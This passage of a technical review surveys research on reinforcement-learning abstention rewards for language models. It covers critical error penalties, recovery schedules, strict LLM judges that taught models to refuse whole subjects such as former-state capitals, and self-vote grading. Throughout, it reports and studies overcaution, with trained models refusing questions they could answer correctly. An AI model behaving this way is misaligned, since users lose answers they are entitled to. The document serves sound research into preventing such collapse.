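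The control tests only one of the three conditions. Removing the hard questions' rewards eliminates the average loss from answering but leaves the shared readout and the separate abstention action in place. The evidence that those two matter comes from the mathematics and the simulations. The experiment shows that an ordinary language model, in which the same weights produce both the decision to answer and the answer itself, can collapse in the predicted way, but Che and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem does not cover such a model.

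A single run with the larger Qwen2.5-7B ended differently. This model was already cautious before training, answering 51% of the questions it could get right when it had the option to abstain and 91% when it did not. It collapsed by the tenth step, and its median chance of answering stayed near 0.0001 for about 6,000 steps, so a developer who stopped the run at step 5,000 would have had a model that refused almost everything. It recovered between steps 6,310 and 7,943, and the median eventually reached 1.0, but the mean reached only 0.65 because the model still refused a sizeable share of these questions. In the matching control, the median rose to 0.93 within ten steps and then to 1.0, without a collapse.

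### How often should developers expect this?

The experiments show that the collapse is possible, but not how common it is. Che and colleagues used one family of models and short factual questions, and they chose the training mixture so that answering everything would lose points. The forced first symbol also matters, because the model must choose before writing any reasoning. Che and colleagues did not test whether the collapse also occurs when a model can work on the question first and then refuse in free text.

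They do argue that the first condition is common. Only three models scored above zero in the first results from AA-Omniscience, which uses a penalty of 1. Che and colleagues assumed, but did not verify, that each model abstains when its confidence is below a sharp threshold. If that is true, training would at first push a model with a negative score towards refusal. Scores have risen a lot since then, so a penalty of 1 is less likely to have this effect on the latest models, although a larger one still could.

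In earlier experiments, described in *Honesty over Accuracy*, Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025) varied the penalty on reasoning tasks. They trained Qwen3-1.7B on Knights and Knaves puzzles, in which the solver must work out who is lying, and Qwen3.5-4B on competition mathematics from the MATH collection. They left out GRPO's normalisation, so the penalties kept their full size.

The table compares their results with TruthRL's for Llama-3.1-8B on CRAG. The second column gives the accuracy of a model that learned to answer almost everything. The third gives the penalty, calculated from that accuracy, above which answering everything loses points.

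| Task | Accuracy when answering everything | Break-even penalty | Penalty in training | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles | 84% | 5.3 | 1, 2 and 5 | Abstains mainly on hard puzzles |
| Puzzles | 84% | 5.3 | 10 | Refuses 97% of easy puzzles, then recovers |
| Puzzles | 84% | 5.3 | 20 | Refuses everything |
| MATH | 89% | 7.8 | 10 | Abstains on 34% |
| CRAG with documents | 60% | 1.5 | 1 | Abstains on 24% |
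| CRAG without documents | 43% | 0.75 | 1 | Abstains on 45% |

The puzzle results fit the first condition well, since the model refused nearly everything only at penalties above 5.3. At λ = 10, abstention on easy puzzles reached 97% around step 80 but fell to 10% by step 300, a much faster recovery than in the 7B experiment. Mohamadi and colleagues interpret the spike as the model learning where to abstain. Bottman and Oblomkov suggest instead that the model's answers improved before it had stopped answering entirely.

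The MATH result is harder to reconcile with a simple warning based on average scores. With a penalty of 10, answering everything gives a negative average score, but the model still answered about two thirds of the problems and got only 2.75% wrong. Mohamadi and colleagues selected the version with the highest reward on a separate set of problems, so the result doesn't rule out a collapse at another point in the same run. A negative average is also only one of the three conditions, and a model that reasons first may be better at separating easy problems from hard ones.

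The models trained by He and colleagues didn't collapse into refusing everything either, although their highest training threshold, 0.9, corresponds to an error penalty of 9. Their training mixed high thresholds with low ones, at which answering usually scores better than refusing, so training always rewarded answering some questions.

Che and colleagues offer several reasons why TruthRL and *TIAR* avoided the collapse. Both used a penalty of 1, so replacing the chosen penalty with 1 changed nothing. Their training questions may also have been easy enough, especially with retrieved documents, that answering everything gained points on average. Che and colleagues add that if neither explanation applies, a rising reward could be the early part of a collapse rather than evidence against one.

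TruthRL's results support the second reason when the model has documents, since Llama's average reward on CRAG was then already positive before training. Without documents, the untrained model got 40.1% of the questions right and 44.5% wrong, and even a version trained to answer everything got only 42.8% right. Answering everything therefore lost points, yet the TruthRL model still answered 55% of the questions, so it had not collapsed into refusing nearly all of them. Something else must have prevented the collapse, unless the training questions were much easier than the test questions or always came with documents. One possible explanation is again that the model reasons before deciding whether to answer, which Che and colleagues' models could not do.

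## How much the safe answer can pay before the model stops trying

With a penalty of 4.5, one model stopped answering questions it could answer, but another still solved most of its puzzles with a penalty of 5. A developer therefore can't predict from the penalty alone when a model will stop trying. Bottman and Oblomkov predict this from the penalty and the model's success rate, which can be measured before training.

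### The critical penalty

Suppose a model can choose between a safe answer, which earns b points for certain, and an attempt, which earns r points if it succeeds and nothing if it fails. If attempts succeed with probability p, an attempt is worth pr on average. In a GRPO group of n samples, of which k are safe answers and the rest are attempts, the expected advantage of a safe answer is

(n − k)/n × (b − pr),

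and that of an attempt is k/n × (pr − b). The mix of samples changes the size of these numbers but not their signs. Bottman and Oblomkov therefore predict that attempts survive training when pr/b is greater than 1.

The usual abstention reward fits this form once λ is added to every score, which leaves the advantages unchanged. Abstaining then earns b = λ, a correct answer earns r = 1 + λ, and a wrong one earns 0. The condition pr/b > 1 becomes

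λ < p/(1 − p).

The right-hand side is the critical penalty. It is 1 for a model that gets 50% of its answers right, 2.3 at 70% and 9 at 90%.

This is the algebra of the break-even threshold again, but here p is the model's average success rate over all the training questions. The average matters only when training makes the model more or less willing to answer all questions at once, instead of question by question. (The first condition for collapse in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* is the same inequality.)

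Bottman and Oblomkov do not divide by the group's standard deviation. They calculate that doing so would lower the switching point on one of their tasks from a ratio of about 1 to a ratio of 0.77.

### Grade-school mathematics

To test the prediction on abstention, Bottman and Oblomkov trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems. Before training, 70.1% of its answers were right, so the critical penalty was 2.34. The model abstained on 2% of the held-out test problems. The table shows how often it abstained after 100 training steps.

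| Error penalty λ | Multiple of the critical penalty | Break-even threshold | Abstention |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.59 | 0.25 | 0.37 | 1% and 3% (two runs) |
| 1.88 | 0.8 | 0.65 | 3% |
| 2.93 | 1.25 | 0.75 | 6% |
| 9.38 | 4 | 0.90 | at least 99% (two runs) |

At the two lowest penalties, the model still answered most of the problems where its original success rate was below the break-even threshold. At the highest penalty, it declined even the problems it had solved in all eight attempts before training. Eight successes out of eight don't prove a success rate above 90% on any one problem, but many problems in that group must have been worth answering.

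So the model moved nearly all at once from answering to abstaining and hardly sorted the problems by difficulty. It sorted them most clearly at a penalty of 2.93, where it abstained on 11% of the problems it had originally solved in at most five of eight attempts and on 1% of the others.

The change may be less sudden than it looks in the table, because Bottman and Oblomkov tested no penalty between 2.93 and 9.38. They also stopped after 100 steps, which may have been too early to see a recovery like that of the puzzle model trained by Mohamadi and colleagues.

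### The race between better answers and safe ones

At a penalty of 2.93, which was above the critical value, the model kept answering because it improved. Within 40 steps, more than 75% of its answers to the training problems were right, which made answering worthwhile again. Abstaining on hard problems could also have raised this percentage, but accuracy rose by a similar amount at a penalty of 0.59, where the model hardly abstained. At a penalty of 9.38, accuracy reached 77% in one run and 80% in the other, below the 90% needed to make answering worthwhile, and answers disappeared from the training samples between steps 40 and 80.

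Bottman and Oblomkov describe this as a race between rising accuracy and a falling number of answers. Above the critical penalty, the model abstains more and answers less, but its remaining answers improve because the reward favors correct ones. If accuracy passes the break-even threshold while answers are still common, the model goes back to answering. If the model stops answering before then, training has no answers left to reinforce.

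The test of this explanation used logic problems, in which a model receives facts and rules and must say whether a goal follows from them. The safe answer was "derivable", which earned 0.6 points even without a valid proof. When the goal did not follow, the honest answer was "underivable", which the model had to support with a list of everything that does follow. One reward gave r points only if a program accepted the list. The control was a lottery that ignored the list and gave r points with probability 0.77, the model's success rate before training. Both gave the same average reward at the start, but better lists did not increase the average reward from the lottery.

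With pr/b at 0.95, just below the predicted threshold, all four models trained with the checking program became less honest at first. At their lowest points, they gave the honest answer on 6% to 48% of the problems where that answer was right. By step 160 they had recovered to 68% to 85%, and their success rate on new problems had risen from 77% to about 86%. All four lottery models ended at 1% or less on honest answers. A lottery model trained at a ratio of 1.07 stayed honest, so random rewards alone do not cause a collapse.

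At a ratio of 0.80, every checked model collapsed too. Before the runs on a harder set of logic problems had finished, Bottman and Oblomkov used a simulation to predict the outcome at a ratio of 0.92. It gave each checked model a 4% to 13% chance of returning to mostly honest answers within 160 steps, and none of the three did. They didn't run a lottery on the mathematics problems, where the only evidence for a race is that accuracy rose in time.

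The collapsed models still represented the difference between the two kinds of logic problem internally, though their answers no longer showed it. After the collapse, a simple classifier fitted to the original model's internal activations could still separate the two kinds well.

### When "correct" is the safe verdict

In code review, the safe answer is to call the program correct. Tests can prove that a program has a bug by finding an input on which it fails, but they can't prove that it has none. A model whose reward is based on tests is therefore rewarded for answering "correct" whenever the tests miss a bug.

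Bottman and Oblomkov trained two small models on Python functions, half of them with a deliberate bug. Answering "correct" always earned 0.3 points. Answering "buggy" earned r points if the model supplied an input that exposed a bug, and 0 otherwise. The table shows the share of buggy programs that each model called buggy and the share of correct programs that it called correct.

| pr/b | Qwen2.5-Coder-3B: buggy | Qwen2.5-Coder-3B: correct | Phi-3.5-mini: buggy | Phi-3.5-mini: correct |
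|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 66% | 80% | 65% | 74% |
| 0.95 | 0% | 100% | 3% | 100% |
| 1.25 | 39% | 97% | 49% | 94% |
| 2 | 74% | 79% | 66% | 78% |
| 3 | 93% | 45% | 87% | 52% |

The collapse at 0.95 fits the prediction. At 1.25, the models nearly stopped reporting bugs, but they were still recovering when training ended.

The early fall comes from the correct programs. On these, training rightly favors the verdict "correct", and the shared weights carry that push over to the buggy programs. Bottman and Oblomkov show that a training step makes the model report more bugs only if the payoff ratio exceeds 1 + κ. On this task,

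κ = s × W(correct)/W(buggy).

Each W is the sum of h(1 − h) over the programs of one kind, where h is the model's chance of saying "buggy", so programs with h near 0 or 1 add little. The coupling s compares how much an update from a correct program affects the verdict on a buggy program with how much an update from another buggy program does. Before training, s was 0.89 for the Qwen model and the ratio of the two sums was 1.04, so κ was 0.92. In terms of the ordinary success rate, bug reports rise from the start only when pr/b is above about 2.1. As the verdicts on correct programs settle, κ shrinks and this threshold falls towards 1.

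A higher reward for "buggy" causes the opposite problem. Above a ratio of about 2.2, the push from the buggy programs outweighs the correct programs' push towards the right verdict. At a ratio of 3, both models rejected about half of the correct programs. When Bottman and Oblomkov trained the Qwen model only on buggy programs, the early fall disappeared, but by step 30 the model called every correct program buggy.

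Every problem in the mathematics runs had an answer, so those runs had no counterpart to the correct programs. Unanswerable questions would be a counterpart, because "I don't know" is the right reply to them. By the same reasoning, mixing them into training should make a model more inclined at first to decline answerable questions, even when the penalty is below the critical value. Bottman and Oblomkov did not test this.

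Across seven combinations of model and task, no run with pr/b above 1 collapsed. This supports using the prediction as a safety check, but several of the measured thresholds come from single runs, and the threshold for code could be anywhere between 0.95 and 2.

### Generous, then cut

If the outcome depends on accuracy, a developer can raise accuracy before making the safe answer attractive. Bottman and Oblomkov propose training first with a payoff ratio well above 1, while keeping the checker, and then cutting the reward for attempts once the model succeeds often enough for the ratio to stay above 1 after the cut.

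They trained a model on the logic problems for 100 steps at a ratio of 3 and then cut the ratio to 0.95, calculated from the original success rate. The model's success rate had by then risen to 87%, so the true ratio after the cut was 1.06. The model gave the honest answer at least 89% of the time over the next 100 steps, whereas models trained at the lower ratio from the start had all gone through the deep fall described above.

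On the harder logic problems, the schedule also improved the final result. An opening phase that rewarded only valid proofs and lists raised the success rate from 66% to 77%. After the cut, three runs with this phase ended with 78% to 82% honest answers, compared with 20% to 47% for three runs without it.

For an abstention reward, the schedule would start with a small error penalty and raise it as the model improves. The gain could be modest. When the grade-school model's accuracy rose from 70% to 79%, its critical penalty rose from 2.3 to 3.8, still far below the 9.4 at which it refused everything. An opening phase can also eliminate abstention permanently, as happened in one of Gao and colleagues' KARL runs. Bottman and Oblomkov tested the schedule only on the logic problems.

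### Changing the objective instead of the payoffs

Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, found a similar limit by experiment. Their reward was 1 for success, c for a safe fallback and 0 for an error, so the critical value of c is the success rate. They trained a small network in a maze where it could head for the goal or for an easily reached safe square. With a fallback reward of 0.1 the network ignored the safe square, and with 0.2 it still sometimes reached the goal. At every tested value from 0.3 up, it soon went only to the safe square. The language model Qwen3-1.7B ended up abstaining on every mathematics problem when the reward for abstaining was 0.4.

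Arora and colleagues also report that useful behavior emerges when the fallback pays less than the current success rate. They tried adjusting c to follow that rate during training, but got better results by replacing the average reward with

(1 − c) × log P(success) + c × log P(no error).

The first logarithm falls without limit as success becomes rare, so the push towards success does not fade as it does under the ordinary reward. With this objective and c = 0.4, the same Qwen model solved 21% of the problems and abstained on 58%.

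The new objective also changes which behavior is best. Suppose a model's answers to a question are right with probability q, and it can choose only how often to answer. Under the ordinary reward, it should never answer when q is below c. Under the new objective, it should answer a share (1 − c)/(1 − q) of the time. With c = 0.8 and q = 0.2, that is once in every four attempts. (If none of the sampled answers to a question is right, the update still favors abstention.)

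On AIME, a mathematics competition, this change let a 4-billion-parameter model at the most cautious setting, c = 0.8, cut its errors from 79.1% to 8.9% while losing only 3.1 points of success. Yet its average reward under the original scheme works out to at most 0.77, while refusing every question would have scored 0.80. The method avoided the collapse partly because it no longer maximized the original reward, which favored collapse. Most users would probably prefer this result to a model that always refuses, which suggests that 0.8 was too high a reward for abstaining on problems this hard.

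### Two sweeps with more gradual results

Bottman and Oblomkov's mathematics runs covered only four penalties. In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) tested more payoffs. They gave 1 point for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one, and varied the reward for abstaining. An answer with probability p of being correct then earns 2p − 1 points on average, so the critical abstention reward is 2p − 1. They trained Granite-3.3-2B and Qwen-3-4B on multiple-choice questions from medical entrance exams, and also trained Granite on competition mathematics. In some runs, they first trained the model on examples where the right reply was "I don't know".

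The critical rewards in the table are calculated from each model's accuracy when it answered all or nearly all the questions.

| Model and task | Accuracy | Critical abstention reward | Abstention at the rewards tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granite, medicine | 47% | −0.06 | 7% at −0.25, 78% at 0, 100% at 0.3 |
| Granite, medicine, after random "I don't know" examples | 40% | −0.20 | 21% at −0.25, 38% at −0.2, 73% at 0 |
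| Granite, mathematics, after "I don't know" examples for its own errors | 27% | −0.47 | 26% at −0.6, 44% at −0.5, 81% at −0.25 |
| Qwen, medicine | 68% | +0.35 | 6.5% at −0.25, 16% at 0, 41% at 0.3 |

The critical reward predicts fairly well where Granite switches from mostly answering to mostly abstaining. But abstention rises over a range of rewards, and Qwen already declined many questions at rewards below its critical value. It tended to decline the questions it was less likely to get right. At a reward of 0.3, 82% of the answers it still gave were correct. Per hundred questions, it gave about 20 fewer correct answers and 22 fewer wrong ones than the original model, which had to answer every time. Roughly 47% of the withheld answers would therefore have been correct, well below the 65% needed to make answering worthwhile at this reward.

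These figures are rough because Jha and colleagues tested on only about 100 questions. There was also no such rise in one set of runs, where Granite, after the examples based on its own errors, declined 4% to 8% of the medical questions at every reward from −0.5 to 0.1. On the mathematics problems, Granite never learned to abstain without preparatory examples. Jha and colleagues attribute this to a lack of exploration, since the original model abstained on only 0.03% of the problems, so training rarely had an abstention to reinforce.

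Mohamadi and colleagues ran a larger sweep of error penalties. Besides the puzzles and competition mathematics described in the previous section, they trained Qwen3-1.7B on medical questions, where it got 50% right without a penalty, so the critical penalty was about 1. The table gives each penalty as a multiple of the critical one so the tasks can be compared.

| Task | Critical penalty | Abstention at multiples of the critical penalty |
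|---|---|---|
| Grade-school mathematics (Bottman and Oblomkov) | 2.3 | 3% at 0.8, 6% at 1.25, at least 99% at 4 |
| Competition mathematics (Mohamadi and colleagues) | 7.8 | 6% at 0.13, 13% at 0.6, 34% at 1.3 |
| Puzzles (Mohamadi and colleagues) | 5.3 | about 30% at 1.9, 100% at 3.8 |
| Medicine (Mohamadi and colleagues) | 1.0 | 46% at 1, 79% at 2, 93% at 5, nearly 100% at 10 |

The two teams agree that a penalty several times the critical value makes a model refuse nearly everything, but they differ about what happens at lower penalties. Mohamadi and colleagues' models started to decline hard questions well below the critical penalty, and some kept answering selected questions well above it. At five times the critical value, the medical model answered only 7% of questions but got 87% of those right, more than the 83% it needed.

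The declined questions were also harder than average. At a penalty of 1 on competition mathematics, the model mostly declined problems that the version trained without a penalty solved only 34% of the time, compared with 88% over all problems.

The sorting was still imperfect. Mohamadi and colleagues give three examples of puzzles that the model trained without a penalty solved at least 98% of the time and the model trained with a penalty of 10 declined roughly 70% to 80% of the time. In one attempt, the model trained with the penalty followed the same reasoning as the other model but stopped just before the solution, citing "the time I've spent and the complexity".

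No experiment explains why these models sorted questions better than the grade-school one. The teams used different models, tasks and training lengths. The puzzles also came in two clearly different difficulty levels, which may have made sorting easier. Reasoning before deciding is not enough, since the puzzle model reasoned first and still refused everything at a penalty of 20.

Stating a penalty in the prompt had much less effect than training on it. Mohamadi and colleagues stated penalties of up to 100 in prompts to 11 leading models of 2024 and 2025. At a penalty of 100, an answer is worthwhile only if it is more than 99% likely to be right. None of the models abstained on any of 1,273 medical questions, although they got 6% to 36% of them wrong. But on graduate-level science questions, GPT-4o's abstention rate rose from 5% without a penalty to 21% at 100. Before penalty training, the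 small medical model abstained on 6.6% of medical questions when the prompt stated a penalty of 1 and on 5.9% when it stated 5. After separate training at each penalty, the rates were 46% and 93%.

Training one model for several penalties worked poorly. Mohamadi and colleagues drew the penalty at random from 0, 1, 2, 5 and 10 and stated it in each prompt. The model's abstention rate varied by only 8 percentage points across penalties, compared with 34 points across models each trained on a single penalty. It behaved much like a model trained at the average penalty of 3.6.

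They therefore keep the separate models and use them in sequence, starting with the one trained at the highest penalty and passing each declined question to the next. On competition mathematics, a sequence that stopped before the model trained without a penalty answered 88.5% of problems correctly and 6.9% wrongly, abstained on 4.6%, and used an average of 1.5 queries per problem. The model trained without a penalty, used alone, was right equally often but wrong 11.4% of the time. When a strict model in the sequence declines a question it could have answered, the only consequence is often an extra query.

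## When a judge's doubt teaches a model to refuse a whole subject

In most of the experiments so far, the grader had reference answers and could usually identify the correct replies. Where no answer key exists, developers often have a second language model judge the answers from its own knowledge. Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, studied how such a judge affects a model that is allowed to abstain. In their main example, after the judge rejected eleven of the model's correct answers, the model stopped answering almost all questions in a category it knew well.

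The study trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B in 814 GRPO runs. For each short factual question, the model either answered or said "I don't know". It earned 1 point if the grader accepted its answer, 0 if the grader rejected it and 0.5 for abstaining, so the break-even threshold was a 0.5 chance of acceptance. Each run used 750 training questions from TriviaQA, PopQA or NQ-open (a version of NaturalQuestions) and about 750 others for testing. In some runs the grader was an answer key, a program that compares the reply with stored reference answers. In others it was a judge model roughly the same size as the trained model, which saw the question and the answer but no reference answer.

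### Why the judge has to be strict

The researchers ask the judge whether an answer is correct and read off the probability it gives to "Yes". By default, they accept an answer if this probability is above 0.5. With Qwen3.5-9B as the judge, they accept 80% of Llama's answers to the PopQA training questions, including about half of the wrong ones. Llama learns to answer nearly everything and gives 18 wrong answers per hundred new questions, compared with 11 after training with the answer key.

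The payoffs explain this. Suppose the judge rejects a share m of right answers and accepts a share w of wrong ones. An answer with probability p of being right then earns p(1 − m) + (1 − p)w on average, which equals the 0.5 points for abstaining when

p = (0.5 − w)/(1 − m − w).

With the default judge, m is 0.13 and w is 0.49, so the model does better by answering whenever it has more than about a 3% chance of being right. The table shows what happens as Yue and Vance raise the probability the judge must reach. The break-even values are calculated from the formula, assuming the judge's mistakes are random across questions.

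| Probability required | Right answers rejected | Wrong answers accepted | Break-even chance of being right | Llama abstains on new questions | Llama refuses former-state capitals it knew |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 (default) | 13% | 49% | 3% | 1% | 0% |
| 0.80 | 26% | 18% | 57% | 26% | 42% |
| 0.94 | 42% | 6% | 85% | 48% | 88% |
| 0.98 | 56% | 2% | none | 61% | 98% |

At the strictest setting, even an answer that is certain to be right scores only 0.44 points on average, less than an abstention. If the rejections were random, refusing everything would be the best policy. But a judge accepts answers to some kinds of question much more readily than to others, so the model can score higher by learning which kinds those are.

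Yue and Vance also tried two other ways to teach abstention. Telling the judge to say "Yes" only when certain had little effect, and the judge still accepted 76% of Llama's answers. When they kept the default judge and raised the reward for "I don't know" to 0.85, the models still answered questions about former-state capitals. (They left out GRPO's normalisation, which can cancel such a change.) However, the default judge was lenient and kept rewarding wrong answers. Qwen2.5-7B gave 33 wrong answers per hundred questions with this judge, about twice as many as with the answer key at the same reward. Only one of the four judge-model combinations they tried did as well as the answer key.

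### The capitals of former states

The PopQA training set contained 17 questions about the capitals of former states. Llama answered 12 correctly, but the strict judge rejected 11 of those answers. It rejected "Rome" as the capital of the Roman Republic because it gave the answer a 0.96 probability of being correct, just below the 0.98 cut-off.

To measure the effect on new questions, Yue and Vance wrote a list of 270 other former states and 65 present-day ones. Before training, Llama could name the capitals of 187 of the former states and all 65 present-day ones. After training with the strict judge, it refused 98% of the questions about those 187 former states and 1% of the questions about the present-day ones. It would no longer name the capital of the Roman Empire, which it had named correctly in all 32 earlier attempts, but it still named the capital of Kazakhstan.

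When the researchers blocked the words "I don't know", the model still gave the right capital for 94% of the questions it had refused, so it was clearly over-abstaining.

Llama lost between 89% and 94% of these capitals when trained with three other strict judges. Qwen2.5-7B lost 53% to 82%, depending on the judge. Strictness alone accounts for part of the loss. When Yue and Vance combined the answer key with enough random rejections to produce the same amount of abstention, Llama lost 50% of the former-state capitals and Qwen2.5-7B lost 19%.

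The trained models also exaggerated the judges' preferences. A judge based on OLMo 2 accepted 16% of Llama's right answers about former states and 54% of those about present-day states. After training with that judge, Llama refused 89% of questions about former states and 5% of those about present-day states. The break-even threshold could explain this. If the model can tell the two groups apart but can't predict the verdict on each answer, it should refuse the group with a 16% acceptance rate, which is below the threshold, and answer the one with 54%, which is above it.

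### Changing twelve verdicts

These results don't yet prove that the twelve training answers caused the loss, because the judges also rejected many other answers. Yue and Vance therefore copied one judge's rejections onto the training questions, removed the judge, and set the verdicts on the twelve answers by hand. They used a Mistral judge's strict verdicts and, for Llama, more lenient verdicts from Qwen3.5-9B, set to accept as many answers as the answer key does.

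| Copied verdicts | Rejected, of the twelve | Llama refuses former-state capitals it knew | Qwen2.5-7B refuses former-state capitals it knew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 0 | 31% | 15% |
| Strict | 4 | 85% | 41% |
| Strict | 8 | 91% | 81% |
| Strict | 12 | 97% | 76% |
| Lenient | 0 | 5% | not tested |
| Lenient | 12 | 90% | not tested |

Each figure averages only two or three runs, whose results sometimes differ widely. In the strict case with none of the twelve rejected, one Llama run refused 9% of the capitals and the other refused 54%. But every run with all twelve rejected lost more capitals than any comparable run with none rejected. Because the graders differed only on those twelve of the 750 questions, this is strong evidence that the twelve verdicts caused most of the loss.

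The break-even threshold does not explain every case. With four of the twelve answers rejected, two thirds still earned the full reward, yet Llama refused 85% of the new capitals. Rejections of other answers probably also made the model more likely to abstain, through the shared weights, but those answers had to be to similar questions. When graders rejected whole types of question but no capitals, the models abstained on about 70% of all new questions but still answered at least 98% of the former-state capitals.

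In *AbstentionOPSD*, Li and Gu (2026) used even fewer examples to change when a model abstains. They trained Qwen3-4B for ten updates on a single arithmetic problem that left out a price needed to solve it. Correct abstentions on unanswerable questions, including some on history and science, rose from 47% to 86%. They used no judge, and trained the model to imitate how it behaves when told to abstain from unanswerable questions. Both results suggest that if a model already represents a category internally, it needs very few examples to start refusing questions in that category.

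### Why rejections spread and rewarded errors do not

Judges also reward wrong answers, but these mistakes hardly affect the model's answers to new questions. When a model answered incorrectly, the judge that had trained it rewarded the answer more often than other judges did, by 34 percentage points on training questions but only 3 points on new ones, because the model had memorised the rewarded errors for individual questions.

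Rejections spread when they follow a pattern the model can recognise. When Yue and Vance rejected most right answers to eight types of question, about 80% of the effect on training questions carried over to new ones. When they rejected answers to a random half of the questions of every type, almost none did. (Judges can also pass on a preference for a form of answer, such as long replies.)

Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, explain the difference mathematically. Training adds up the updates from many questions. If the grader's errors push the weights in unrelated directions, their sum grows only with the square root of the number of questions, while the correct signal grows in proportion to that number. With 100 times as many questions, the sum of the errors becomes 10 times as large and the signal 100 times. Errors that share a direction grow as fast as the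 signal, so a larger batch doesn't remove them. In their experiments on mathematics, reversing 30% of the verdicts at random left the direction of the update unchanged, but reversing the same share by a common rule changed it.

The option to abstain may make such rejections more harmful. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained models on arithmetic without that option and found that systematic rejections mostly just delayed learning. When the grader rejected every answer in English, a Qwen model learned to answer in Chinese and its arithmetic still improved. A model can't get around a judge's doubt about Constantinople by switching languages, but it can earn half a point by answering "I don't know." The tasks are too different for this comparison to be conclusive, but *Checking the Checkers*, a review of 58 studies by Gupta and Joshi (2026), likewise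 concludes that the structure of a grader's errors matters more than their frequency.

### More judges, same doubts

Replacing a single judge with a majority vote of five did not remove the blind spot in Yue and Vance's test. They adjusted the vote to accept 35% of answers, as the strict single judges had, but it still rejected ten or eleven of the twelve training answers. After training, Llama refused 95% of the former-state capitals it had known, and Qwen2.5-7B refused 85%.

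The judges tended to reject the same answers. In a comparison of four judges from different developers, at least two of the other three also rejected 76–88% of the right PopQA answers that any one judge had rejected. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, found a similar overlap in nine models from seven families that judged whether one sentence follows from another. The average correlation between their errors was 0.39. With k judges and an average correlation φ, the number of effectively independent votes is

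k/(1 + (k − 1)φ) = 9/(1 + 8 × 0.39) ≈ 2.2.

The problem may grow as judges improve, because *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports that more capable models make more similar mistakes. But a much stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 5.5 at its default setting, avoided this blind spot, and models trained with it did not refuse questions about any capital they had known.

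The five-judge vote might also work better at a more lenient setting. It separated right from wrong answers better than its members did, so it didn't need to be as strict to reject the same number of errors. It would then have rejected only two to four of the twelve answers, but Yue and Vance did not train a model with the more lenient setting.

### What overall figures miss

A developer who monitors accuracy and abstention could easily overlook the missing capitals. In the lenient experiment with edited verdicts, Llama abstained on 8% of new PopQA questions when the grader accepted the twelve answers and on 6% when it rejected them. The model that had learned to refuse the category abstained slightly less overall. Its score, which counts an abstention as half a right answer, was 71.4 out of 100 instead of 74.1, a drop that could have many causes. The regular test set of 750 questions contained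 only 11 former-state capitals that Llama knew. Abstaining on all of them would raise the abstention rate by 1.5 percentage points.

Strict judges raise the overall abstention rate, but no more than equally strict random rejections do. Across the three sets of questions, models trained with strict judges withheld 25.5 answers they knew per hundred new questions, while models trained with random rejections withheld 26.6 at the same abstention rate. The judges mainly changed which questions the models refused.

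Yue and Vance recommend checking each kind of question separately, before and after training. Before training, a developer can collect answers that the model gives consistently and count how many the judge rejects for each kind of question. Strict judges rejected 75% of consistent answers about former states, compared with 39–46% of consistent answers overall. This count also pointed to a second category, questions of the form "In what country is X?". Models trained with strict judges refused 83% of new questions of this form that Llama had answered correctly almost every time, compared with 42% for models trained with random rejections and 3% for models trained with the answer key.

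The count works only if the categories are narrow enough. Questions about capitals as a whole had the lowest rejection rate of the ten kinds, at 18%, because most were about familiar countries. With a more lenient judge, the count also failed to predict which kinds the model would refuse most. A developer therefore still needs to test the trained model on new questions of each kind. The developer also needs to block the response "I don't know" to see whether the model can correctly answer the questions it refuses.

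### When the answer key is the problem

An answer key can reject right answers too. On NQ-open, the reference answers are short, and the program failed to recognise 37–39% of right answers, compared with 4–13% on the other two sets. In four of six runs, Qwen2.5-7B ended up saying "I don't know" to every question. Before training, when it was forced to answer, its answers matched the key on only 26% of new questions. Answering everything would therefore have earned about 0.26 points per question, compared with 0.5 for abstaining. A similar imbalance preceded the collapses under large penalties.

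Besides refusing to answer, these models became less able to answer correctly. When the researchers blocked refusals, the four collapsed models were right on about 4% of new questions, and 45% of these attempts produced no answer. The rejections on NQ-open were spread over all kinds of question, which may be why the models learned to refuse everything instead of one category.

### Letting the model grade itself

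Yue and Vance's alternative needs neither a judge nor an answer key during training. Before training, they ask the model each question 32 times. If at least 20 of the answers agree, the majority answer becomes the reference. Otherwise, only "I don't know" earns a reward.

Even graders that had the right answers did little to improve the models' choice of which questions to answer. Yue and Vance compared each trained model with its untrained version. They made the untrained model abstain equally often, on the questions where its 32 answers agreed least. On a scale from 0 to 100, models trained with the answer key scored 0.8 points below this rule on average, and those trained with Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 0.3 above it. Zhang, Wang and colleagues had reached a similar conclusion about TruthRL. Training still helps in practice, because the trained model needs one attempt per question instead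 of 32.

The table shows the PopQA results. A right answer counts as 100 and an abstention as 50.

| Trained with | Qwen2.5-7B: score | Qwen2.5-7B: former-state capitals refused | Llama-3.1-8B: score | Llama-3.1-8B: former-state capitals refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 65.3 | – | 80.7 | – |
| Answer key | 71.4 | 0% | 83.7 | 2% |
| Model's own vote | 71.2 | 9% | 82.9 | 11% |
| Qwen3.5-9B judge, strict | 66.9 | 82% | 69.0 | 98% |
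| Claude Sonnet 5.5 as judge | 72.8 | 0% | 84.2 | 0% |

Across both models and all three question sets, the own vote averaged 0.2 points below the answer key, and none of its 18 runs collapsed. With only six combinations of model and question set, the average for other combinations could plausibly be anywhere from 2.3 points below the key to 1.9 points above it.

The method fails when a model is consistently wrong. On TriviaQA, Qwen2.5-7B's answers were right half the time only when about 29 of 32 samples agreed. A cut-off of 20 therefore rewarded many errors, and the trained model gave 28 wrong answers per hundred questions and scored 3.4 points lower than with the answer key. Raising the cut-off to 27 closed the gap, but finding the right value requires some labelled questions, and even 100 of them gave only a rough estimate, ranging from 15 to 31 samples. Setting the cut-off too high also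 makes a model refuse questions it could answer. When all 32 samples had to agree, Llama refused to give 59% of the former-state capitals it had known.

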